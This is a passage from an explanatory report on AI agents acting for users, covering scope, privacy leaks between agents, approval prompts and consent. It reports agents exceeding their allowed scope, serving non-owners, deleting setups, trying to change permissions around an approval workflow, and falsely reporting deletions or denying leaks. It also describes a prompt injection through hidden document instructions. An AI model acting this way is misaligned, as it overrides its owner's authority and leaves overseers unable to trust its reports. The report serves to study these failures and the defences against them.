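| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

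More reasoning made no difference on average. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack, so a filter for prompt injections would not prevent most of the overstepping. The last row shows only a correlation, because agents may ask more often when a limit is already fairly clear.

An enforced scope would have prevented both violations above. Emily's agent needed permission to read her mail but not to delete it, and the other agent needed to read the forum but not to post.

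*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), another study of harmless tasks, points out that listing what the agent may do in the prompt makes this behavior harder to measure, because the agent only has to compare each action with the list. Users rarely write such lists, so a test that includes one is easier than ordinary use. The paper therefore calls for pairs of prompts that are identical except for the passage about consent.

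Newer evidence is consistent with these findings. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported finding unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That rate isn't comparable with the 19.2% above, because the tasks and definitions differ. In September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably keep to its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision suggests that the problem persists in very recent models, though it doesn't show how often it occurs. In both cases, permissions enforced outside the model could have blocked any forbidden action that went through a tool they covered.

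### Requests from people who are not the owner

Alice's agent will receive requests from Bob, from his agent and from strangers, and it should not treat these as instructions from Alice. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in agents that had email and chat accounts and could use a command line. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner who had set it up and controlled it.

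The agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners. The table lists some of their actions, each with a control from earlier sections that would have prevented it.

| What an agent did without its owner's permission | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails with senders and subjects, then the full text of nine emails unrelated to that person | A mail tool that applies the permissions of whoever made the request |
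| Disclosed a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details from its owner's mail | A check of each recipient against a list of permitted readers |
| Ran commands and transferred files for non-owners | Separate, narrower permissions for requests from non-owners |
| Reset its owner's email setup to protect a non-owner's secret | The owner's approval before any destructive action |
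| Revealed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him | The same check of recipients |

The agents refused some requests, including one to transfer their configuration files and one to help forge an email. They generally refused requests that looked harmful and complied with the rest, even when doing so did nothing for the owner. But a request can look harmless even when the person making it has no authority. Listing someone's emails, for example, is harmless when the owner asks for it but may not be when someone else does. An agent that uses its owner's access for anyone whose request looks harmless is a confused deputy, and better judgement about harm would only partly fix that.

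Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. The participants were trying to break the agents, and the software was at an early stage. The agents had unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on their tools. A careful company would grant much less access, but the agents had the kind that makes a personal assistant useful. Anyone with an email address also gets mail from strangers.

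The agent that reset the email setup also reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. Owners therefore need a record of what happened that doesn't come from the agent.

### What agents tell other people's agents

Suppose Bob's agent asks why Tuesday at ten won't work. Alice's agent could answer that she is busy, that she has health reasons, or that she has an appointment at a particular clinic. Wang and Jiang (2026), in *AgentSocialBench*, would class these answers as no leak, a partial leak and a full leak. For each scenario they calculate

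leakage rate = (private items partly or fully disclosed) / (all private items).

Earlier tests such as PrivacyLens, with 493 scenarios, and AgentDAM, with 246, examined one agent at a time. AgentSocialBench has more than 300 scenarios in which agents work with other agents or with several people. Wang and Jiang ran them on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. When agents of different users coordinated without privacy instructions, they leaked 14% to 29% of the private items, depending on the model.

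The rate was much higher, 40% to 67%, when the agents served the same user but handled different parts of that person's life. In one scenario, a health agent has to help a social agent plan a hike with friends without revealing that the user is having chemotherapy. The agents were apparently more guarded with outsiders than with one another. That is somewhat reassuring for Alice, but once her health agent has told her social agent about a diagnosis, she depends on the social agent to keep it from her friends.

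Written rules reduce the problem but don't solve it. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents with different owners a shared goal, private memories and explicit privacy rules. For example, an agent might have to agree on a schedule without revealing its owner's meetings with another company. Across 100 scenarios and 16 pairings of models, 66% to 76% of runs met the privacy requirements, and in the rest an agent broke a rule it had been given in writing.

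Disclosures tend to come early. Park and colleagues found that about 75% of the most severe violations occurred within an agent's first three interactions. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports that leakage was up to three times as high in six-turn conversations as in one-turn conversations. The findings are compatible if most of that rise comes in the first few turns. In that case, a cap on messages, like SAGA's, would protect Alice's secrets only if it were so low that the agents could hardly arrange a meeting. A check on outgoing content has to work from the first message.

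### Private details that look relevant

Agents rarely volunteer a secret unrelated to the task. They are more likely to leak details attached to something the other side needs, as Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) show in *PiSAs* with 265 workplace scenarios. The researchers label every fact by whether the task requires it and who may see it. An agent commits a violation if it passes on a fact the task doesn't require, or if any fact reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

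In one of their examples, which is almost exactly Alice's case, an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven because of a medical appointment. The next table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol passed on different kinds of unnecessary facts when a single agent had access to everything.

| Kind of fact | Share passed on |
|---|---|
| Personal facts unrelated to the task | 0.2% |
| Private details attached to a fact the task requires | 35.7% |
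| Facts that look relevant but should not affect the decision | 42.9% |

Alice's agent is therefore unlikely to mention her appointment when discussing budgets, but it might well do so when explaining why she is busy. A minimiser that passes on only her free hours would remove that detail before the conversation starts.

Gupta and colleagues also tested a version in which each user has a separate agent and agents learn about other users only by asking. This version is the closest to the Alice and Bob case, although all the users belong to one team. The agents had a strong instruction to protect privacy. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

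| Model | Unnecessary facts passed on | Facts exposed to a person who may not see them | Required facts gathered | Tasks solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 19.7% | 15.2% | 55.4% | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 53.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 13.4% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |

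Gupta and colleagues emphasize the share of runs that failed, which ranged from 79.6% to 100% across all models and designs. But they also count a run as failed if the agent misses a single required fact, so this range doesn't measure privacy alone. The first two columns are more informative, though they also tend to overstate leaks, because a fact counts as leaked if it got out in any of three attempts.

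When agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were given both private and shared memory, they sent one another fewer messages and disclosed less in them. But they also wrote private facts into the shared memory, where other users' agents could read them. Exposure to the wrong people rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%. Access rules on each stored item would address this if someone labels the items correctly.

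### Leaks that the final answer doesn't show

Alice might find nothing wrong with her agent's final message to Bob, even though an earlier message to the booking agent contained her medical details. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) looked for such cases in 4,979 runs on older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these runs, a coordinating agent passed work to another agent in the same system. The study counted any sensitive field that the task didn't strictly need as a leak.

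Messages between the agents leaked private content in 68.8% of runs, while final answers did so in only 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, a message or the shared memory leaked private content but the final answer did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that checking only final answers therefore misses 41.7% of violations. This understates their result, because 41.7% is a share of all runs and amounts to about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere.

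Not everyone would call these messages a privacy breach, since one organisation may run both agents and the messages may never reach an outsider. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a strict data minimisation rule, under which even internal sharing needs a reason. The objection is weaker for Alice, whose booking agent may belong to another company.

Agents can also disclose private information through their actions. *AgentTell* (2026) examined this in agents that operate a web browser. For example, an agent that registers its user for an event on a particular congregation's page reveals the user's religion, even if it writes nothing about it. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent then told its user that it had disclosed no personal details. All six models tested did this. Information-flow control could stop such a leak only if it covered clicks and page visits as well as messages.

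### Does withholding more cost completed tasks?

An agent that tells Bob nothing protects every secret but can't arrange a meeting with him. In most tests, agents that withhold information do worse at their tasks, though how much worse varies a lot. Park and colleagues give the clearest comparison, because they ran their scenarios with and without privacy rules. The table shows averages over four partner models.

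| Model that starts the conversation | Task completed, no privacy rules | Task completed, with rules | Privacy kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.8% | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.0% | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.8% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 39.3% | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |

All four models did worse under the privacy rules on a measure that gives credit for partial progress. The two stronger models' task completion rates also fell by about ten percentage points. But the two weaker models completed slightly more tasks with the rules, which doesn't fit the general conclusion that privacy rules degrade collaboration.

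The last column shows how often runs succeeded at both the task and privacy. If the two were unrelated, GPT-5.1 would manage both in 0.713 × 0.740 = 53% of runs, close to the actual 54.3%. For Qwen 3, the same calculation gives 32%, far above the actual 18.5%. So Qwen 3 tended to finish tasks in the runs where somebody broke a privacy rule, while GPT-5.1 showed no such pattern.

Agents under privacy rules also failed in ways other than leaking information. In about 35% of the cases that Park and colleagues sampled, agents stayed so vague that the other side kept asking for clarification. In 41% of the task failures they sampled, an agent invented details instead of saying that it couldn't share the real ones. If Alice's agent made up a free hour to avoid explaining a busy one, Bob would turn up to a meeting she couldn't attend, which would do much more damage than an honest refusal.

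Technical filters cut leaks far more than instructions do, at a measurable price.

| Measure | Change in leaks | Change in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy instructions, two-party exchanges (Wang and Jiang) | 36% → 32% | Tasks completed: 81.8% → 79.5% |
| Privacy instructions, group exchanges (Wang and Jiang) | 11% → 13% | Tasks completed: 86.6% → 88.1% |
| Filter on internal messages and memory (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | 31.5% → 2.4% | Tasks completed: 78.6% → 73.9% |
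| Filter on what a single agent gathers (Gupta and colleagues) | 24.8% → about 6% | Required facts gathered: 97.0% → 77.9% |

The rows count leaks differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable. In the second row, privacy instructions slightly increased leakage, which Wang and Jiang call the abstraction paradox. They instructed agents to replace a diagnosis with a phrase such as "has some health considerations". Full disclosures dropped sharply, but agents that would otherwise not have mentioned the subject now had an approved way to bring it up. For Alice's calendar, "busy" is therefore safer than any tactful paraphrase of the reason.

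Sharma and colleagues see the trade-off as a structural feature of current agents. In their 4,410 dialogue scenarios, models that shared more of the facts the task required also shared more of those they should have withheld. Qwen3 8B in its reasoning mode shared 33.0% of the necessary facts and 2.2% of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5% and 0.8%. Each user profile contained 147 facts on average, so even a 2% rate could mean several inappropriate disclosures. All the models had openly available weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the strongest current models.

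Only some tasks make the trade-off unavoidable. Gupta and colleagues built each of their scenarios so that a correct solution doesn't require sharing anything inappropriate. Any loss there comes from the agent's poor judgement or a crude filter, and a better system could in principle avoid both. *MAGPIE* (2025) consists of 200 negotiations in which the private information is part of the problem, as it would be if Alice could meet Bob only by moving her appointment. Even an agent with better judgement would face the trade-off in such a case, and Alice should be the one to decide.

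### When the platform fails

An agent can respect every limit and still have its messages exposed. The security firm Wiz reported that outsiders could read private messages on Moltbook, the social network for agents. The exposure came from the platform's failure to protect them, not from an agent misjudging what to share. Moltbook's rule that an owner must approve each private conversation could not prevent this, because approval controls who may write to an agent, not who can read stored messages.

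Proper access control on the stored messages would have prevented the exposure. Even without it, end-to-end encryption would have protected the text, because the platform would have held only messages it couldn't read. Neither measure depends on the language model, so testing the agents' judgement would not have revealed the weakness.

### Would agents do better or worse in real use?

These tests probably make agents look worse than they would in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases where an agent had already gone wrong, and they deliberately left the forbidden actions open. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave agents a median of 29 sensitive fields when a task needed only three. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Messages between agents leaked in 68.8% of runs in the main test, but in 28% to 35% of runs in a smaller sample without attacks.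 They attribute this gap to the attacks in the main test, but the main test's runs without attacks had a leak rate of 69.3%.

The tests also miss some failures. Zhang and colleagues count only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so they don't record oversteps that nobody foresaw. Gupta and colleagues test agents with cooperative users and no attackers. They also test one task at a time, so they can't detect when an agent learns a fact in one task and reveals it in a later one.

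Simulated tests may also underestimate how often agents leak private information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) compared agents' leaks in a static test with their leaks when they operated real applications on a screen. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0% of static cases and in 6 of 14 live runs (42.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 54.5% of static cases and in 8 of 10 live runs (80%). The live samples are very small, so these rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's live rate is about 21% to 67%, which is still above its static rate. Sonnet's interval is about 49% to 94%, which includes its static rate.

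Agents need separate tests against hostile counterparts, since Bob's agent may be trying to extract information. *ConVerse* (2025) provides more than 800 attacks in which an outside agent tries to manipulate a user's assistant over several turns. Its definition of a leak is narrower than AgentLeak's. According to *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same test, an attack on privacy succeeds only if the targeted information reaches the outside agent. Emails sent without the user's explicit consent count separately, as unauthorised actions.

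Newer models sometimes do much better than older ones, but not always. With a separate agent for each user, Kimi K2.5 shared 47.5% of unnecessary facts, while its successor, Kimi K3, shared only 19.7%. In the same setting, GPT-6 Astra shared slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol (11.9% against 9.2%) and solved fewer tasks. Figures for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet are therefore not reliable estimates for 2026 models, though the 2026 models tested still share some unnecessary facts.

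Some uncertainty remains because language models do most of the scoring. The judges that Gupta and colleagues used agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 88.7% of decisions. People also disagree about what is private. Human annotators agreed with the test's labels in 86.5% of cases on whether a fact was appropriate to the task, and in 80.6% on who may see it. When a model passes on about 10% of the facts it should have withheld, a reasonable person may have shared some of them too.

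## When should a person be asked?

Alice's agent could avoid many of these mistakes by asking her before it acts. To arrange one meeting, it would ask before reading her calendar, writing to Bob's agent, sending her free hours, delegating the booking and paying for the room. After a few weeks, Alice would probably approve the requests without reading them. If the agent asks only once, at the start, her answer can't cover steps that nobody has planned yet, such as paying $240 for a room.

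Commercial products tend towards one extreme or the other. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that its permission settings covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. They couldn't set any browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Claude and Codex asked for approval by default, but also appeared to let a model review some actions, with little indication of how it decided.

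### What people approve

Some users stop answering approval prompts. The 2026 paper *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Because the sample includes only incidents, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

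Experiments show more clearly how people respond when they do read the question. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, then ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

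Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

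Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Alice could make the same mistake with "Send agenda.pdf to Bob?" if her agent had pasted her calendar into the agenda. Asking her about each step separately wouldn't help unless the prompt showed her what the file contained.

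Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared ways of deciding when to ask. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

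The first group decided whether to allow each action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants. The third group set rules in advance for four categories of action, then answered any questions the rules left open.

| Who decides | Questions per person | Overreach approved when asked | All overreach that went ahead | Total time per person |
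|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% | 142 s |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% | 120 s |
| The person's rules, then the person | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% | 129 s |

In this script, at least, the model correctly referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who then approved nearly half of them.

These results don't fit a simple account of approval fatigue, because the group that answered the most questions approved the smallest share of overreach. But the whole study took about 11 minutes on average, which left little time for fatigue to develop, and no real money or data was at stake. Hossain and colleagues also made half their requests unsafe. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row may pay less attention to the next one, but neither experiment tested that.

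### What makes an approval meaningful

An agent may also go around the approval process. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala describes a test of a company assistant that could file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried within seconds to change the permission directly instead of filing a request as it was supposed to. Nobody had told it to do this, and nobody was attacking it. Vuppala doesn't say whether the attempt succeeded.

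He proposes a design in which the assistant can't make the change even if it tries. Its own connection can only check who has access. A separate service holds the credential for changing access, and the assistant never sees it. When the designated approver agrees, the service reads the approved account, dashboard and level of access from the workflow's record, not from anything the assistant writes. The service also checks that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

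The employee's confirmation is equally narrow. It allows one named agent to file one request for one account to view one dashboard. If Alice's agent finds only a $240 room, her approval could be limited in the same way.

| Requirement | Alice's approval | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| It names the exact operation, recipient and limit | Book Room 4 from this booking service on 14 October, for at most $240 | The agent books a different room or pays someone else |
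| It expires | Valid until six this evening | The agent uses it after Alice's plans have changed |
| It works once | One booking, with any retry returning the same booking | The agent books a second room |
| The agent can't give it itself | Alice confirms on her phone | The agent approves its own request |

Rich Authorization Requests can carry the details in the first row. Hossain and colleagues add that the prompt should show the action as trusted software recorded it, because the agent's own description may be wrong. If the details change after Alice approves them, the system has to check again.

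An agent that operates Alice's browser may be able to click "Approve" itself, so a click doesn't prove that she approved the request. Vuppala considers a signed-in session sufficient for some routine requests, but for riskier ones he wants something the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap to unlock a passkey (a login credential stored on a person's device).

A tap shows that Alice responded, but not that she understood the question or could have stopped the action. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act and procedures to follow. Alice's approval has no effect if the agent has already paid for the room before asking her.

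### Standing rules

Alice can avoid many questions from her agent by setting rules in advance. She might allow it to share her free hours with anyone she has accepted as a contact, forbid it to say why she is busy at other times, and require it to ask before paying more than $200. The agent can follow the first two rules without asking her anything, but she still has to decide on each payment over $200.

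Most of Yan's participants preferred to decide later. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 133 followed a participant's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group approved so much. People with a "never" rule weren't asked about that category, so those who were asked may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of all overreach went ahead even when the actions blocked by "never" rules are included in the total. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that decided on every action remained reliable, but the difference from the model-assisted group did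 not.

The categories were also broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. "Never" would have blocked nothing useful for private information, because every such action in the script was overreach. Still, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", but they couldn't have known which actions the script contained. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on repeated choices, for example allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

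Rules about categories also depend on sorting each tool into the right category. Yan built a separate program that used a language model to sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in blocked categories. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but increased unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

Rules can also distinguish between people. In Trilogy AI's *[Opinion] Federation Without Governance Is a Loaded Gun*, David Proctor, who works on a protocol for messages between agents of different owners, reports that his agent answered a colleague's agent without showing him the exchange. The protocol now lets him set rules for each contact and topic. As in SAGA, the most specific rule applies, so he can make an exception for one colleague. Yan's program instead applies the strictest matching rule, which is safer but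 allows no exceptions to a general "never".

One of Proctor's settings, "escalate", lets the agent answer by itself unless a message seems important. He writes that the agent enforces his limits mechanically, but under this setting a language model judges which messages are important enough to show him.

### Predicting the answer

If Alice has answered many similar questions, software may be able to guess her next answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people 20 questions each about sharing data with an assistant's tools, which included calendars, banks and a hospital booking service. Participants could choose to always share, share this time, refuse this time or always refuse.

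The researchers then built a model that combines two methods to predict a person's choices. The first is a language model that uses the person's earlier decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. The second is collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products. It finds people who made similar choices and uses their answers to predict the person's missing answers.

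The combined model was right in 85.1% of cases. It wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so approving every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model was right in only 66.9% of cases when it had no record of a person's earlier decisions, though it did refuse some requests. Decisions from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

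The model can also answer only when it is confident and leave the rest to the user. With a strict confidence threshold, it answered only 25.9% of requests, and 94.4% of those answers were correct. Out of 100 requests, it would get one or two wrong and leave about 74 to the user.

The model made more errors with some kinds of sensitive data. It was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time and about personal identification numbers 61.9% of the time. Most of these mistakes were refusals. It refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users would have allowed, which would inconvenience users but not expose their card numbers. Employment details were more worrying, because the model granted 28.6% of the requests that users had refused.

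The model's accuracy also varied between people, exceeding 90% for 35.4% of them but averaging only 69.7% for the fifth whose choices it predicted worst. People who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others tended to be harder to predict. Alice may be one of them if she tells her clinic everything and her business contacts very little.

### Is a predicted yes consent?

Wu and colleagues argue that agents need automated permissions because they use more data than anyone can reasonably review. People's own answers are also an imperfect standard. Only 18.7% of their participants made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data types they saw, and sharing too much was more common than sharing too little. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A prediction based on many of Alice's choices might be more consistent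 than an answer she gives when she is tired.

But the model learns from those same choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work rather than growing trust. A model trained on such approvals would learn to approve requests that Alice accepts when she is tired. Collaborative filtering may improve the model's guesses by treating other people's willingness to share as evidence of hers, but those people cannot consent for her.

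The accuracy figures also leave out the cases where consent matters most. Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of answers on average, and excluded people who gave few of them. In the remaining answers, people made a choice for one occasion and asked the assistant to check with them next time. If Alice has asked the assistant to check with her, a program that acts on a prediction of her answer ignores her instruction, even if the prediction is correct.

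A prediction of what Alice would probably say is therefore not consent by itself, because she hasn't made the decision. She could, however, authorise the software to decide for her within limits, for example about sharing her free hours with existing contacts. Her consent would then come from that authorisation, and the software would use the prediction only to act on it. The limits should reflect how serious a mistake would be. If the software wrongly refuses to share her free hours, the agent can still ask her, but if the software wrongly sends Bob the reason for her appointment, she can't take it back.

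Predictions can also help decide when to ask a person, without replacing that person's answer. Wu and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain cases to the user and excluding types of data on which people disagree widely. Hossain and colleagues propose a similar division for rules that software can check. Their monitor traces where each file came from and compares the proposed action with the user's instructions, so a person would need to see only the cases it couldn't decide. When they used it to block actions, unsafe actions by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of runs with malicious instructions, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The tests used two small models, and the monitor worked less well when its records were incomplete.

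### One approval for several steps

Carrying out a single decision often takes several technical steps. To book the $240 room, the agent may have to reserve it, pay the deposit and confirm the booking. If Alice has approved the room, the date and the total price, the agent doesn't need to ask her again at each step. Zhou and Zhang recommend reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related operations into one clearly limited request.

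A single-use approval can cover one booking rather than one call to a tool. A second room or a new recipient requires another decision. ConLeash, the system presented in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), enforces a limit of this kind. According to Yan, it reuses an approval only within specified tools and arguments.

A refusal has to cover everything the user meant to prevent. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem of an agent that is refused permission and finds another way to do the same thing. If Alice refuses to let her agent upload her calendar to a scheduling service, it shouldn't paste the entries into an email to that service. If the system records her refusal only as a block on the upload tool, the agent could still send that email.

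### Choosing a plan that needs no new permission

The agent may not need to ask at all if it can find another way to do the job. Under Zhou and Zhang's planning condition, introduced earlier, it looks for a good enough plan π whose permissions A(π) all lie within the current grant G:

A(π) ⊆ G.

For Alice's meeting, suppose that

G = {read her calendar, send free hours to Bob's agent, search for rooms, book one room on 14 October for at most $200}.

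She also wants a private room with space for two. Her agent considers four plans.

| Plan | Permission missing from G | Good enough? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare free hours directly and book a private room for $180 | None | Yes | Go ahead |
| Compare free hours directly and book a private room for $240 | Spending another $40 | Yes | Ask only if no cheaper room will do |
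| Upload the calendar to a service that finds both a time and a room | Disclosing the calendar to that service | Yes | Choose another plan |
| Compare free hours directly and book a desk in a shared office for $90 | None | No | Reject it |

Only the first plan meets both conditions, so the agent can book the $180 room without asking Alice. If somebody else takes that room first, the agent can ask her to approve the extra $40. It could also offer her a shorter booking within the limit, or ask whether a shared office would be acceptable after all.

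The agent has to search before it knows which plans exist. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest authorising limited exploration first and requesting any extra permission separately. Searching for rooms needs only a date and a number of people, so Alice can allow it without revealing her calendar. If the agent then needs more permission, it can tell her the alternatives when it asks.

Prudentia needed fewer human interventions on AgentDojo, which is some evidence that this kind of planning reduces interruptions. The result doesn't show whether real users would make better decisions as a consequence.

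The condition also leaves the agent to judge what is "good enough". If it decides that only a room with a view will do, the $180 room no longer qualifies and the $240 room seems necessary. Alice should therefore be able to see the standard the agent used as well as the permission it wants. Some plans are also hard to rank. For instance, one might read more of her private data on her own computer, while another sends a smaller amount to an outside company. The agent can't rank these from the grant alone, so it should show Alice both plans and let her choose.

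## Is the user's permission enough if the other side objects?

Even if Alice approves the room, the date and the price, the booking service can refuse to deal with her agent. Suppose its terms require customers to make bookings themselves. Alice has an account and could book the room herself, but she would rather leave it to her agent. Whether her permission is enough depends on whether the agent is using her access to the service or needs access of its own.

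### The agent as a way of using Alice's access

In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent needs no separate access because it only exercises an entitlement the user already has. Under their principle of delegation, anyone entitled to use a service should be able to do so through an authenticated agent, and there should be a strong presumption against blocking it. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, since a hospital that blocks the surrogate also blocks the patient's own authority.

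Services can stop customers from lending their accounts to other people, so one objection is that they can also stop customers from using agents. Pattison and colleagues answer that a human borrower gets something they would otherwise have to pay for, whereas an AI agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. They also compare the agent to a browser, arguing that a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser someone uses, or on whether they use an agent instead.

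This answer overlooks the agent's developer, which may well gain something. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Meta discloses that people's use of its agent, Muse, can influence the ads they see. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent oversteps its authority if it collects training data for its developer, but advertising is harder to judge if the user has agreed to it.

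The word "entitled" raises a bigger difficulty. Alice's right to use the booking service comes largely from her contract with it. If the contract allows only personal use, the service can reply that she never had a right to use it through an agent. Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws and terms of service give platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents. They argue that this should change, so their argument doesn't establish what Alice can insist on today.

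They also attach conditions. Agents must identify themselves and their principals, but where a user could have browsed anonymously, the agent could show that it is authorised without naming them. Services must disclose what they block and why. Any restriction must address a concrete risk by the least restrictive means, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. The table shows how they assess some common reasons for blocking agents.

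| Reason for blocking | Pattison and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|
| Server costs, fraud, safety or the privacy of third parties | Can be legitimate |
| Conduct that would be illegal if the user did it | Legitimate if the block targets that conduct and not agents in general |
| Keeping a space for humans, such as a support group | Legitimate in exceptional cases |
| Speculative risks | Probably illegitimate |
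| Keeping customers' data locked in, or keeping competitors out | Probably illegitimate |
| Protecting advertising revenue | Possibly illegitimate, since users may already block ads |

The argument doesn't help Alice's agent contact Bob. Alice has no prior right to his attention, so he can refuse her contact request without giving a reason.

### Why a service might refuse

Amazon takes the opposite view. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon said that applications which buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon compares them to food delivery apps, which deal with restaurants, and to online travel agencies, which deal with airlines.

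Some of Amazon's objections concern security. An agent that logs in as a customer can reach account pages and past orders, and Amazon can't tell who is looking at them. If the agent's developer stores the customer's password, a breach at the developer could expose the Amazon account. Amazon also says that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Agents can also be expensive to serve. Pattison and colleagues have heard from platforms that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would, though this figure is hearsay.

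Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It sells advertising on its shopping pages and has its own shopping agents. Perplexity, whose agent Amazon has tried to block, said Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier (Insurance Journal, 2025).

A security concern can be real even if it is also convenient for the company that raises it. Pattison and colleagues' test of the least restrictive means is useful here because it can be applied without knowing Amazon's motive. If the problem is stored passwords, for example, Amazon could let customers authorise agents through delegation tokens. That would not address lost advertising, so Amazon's response to that proposal would be some evidence of how much each reason matters to it.

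### Amazon's case against Perplexity

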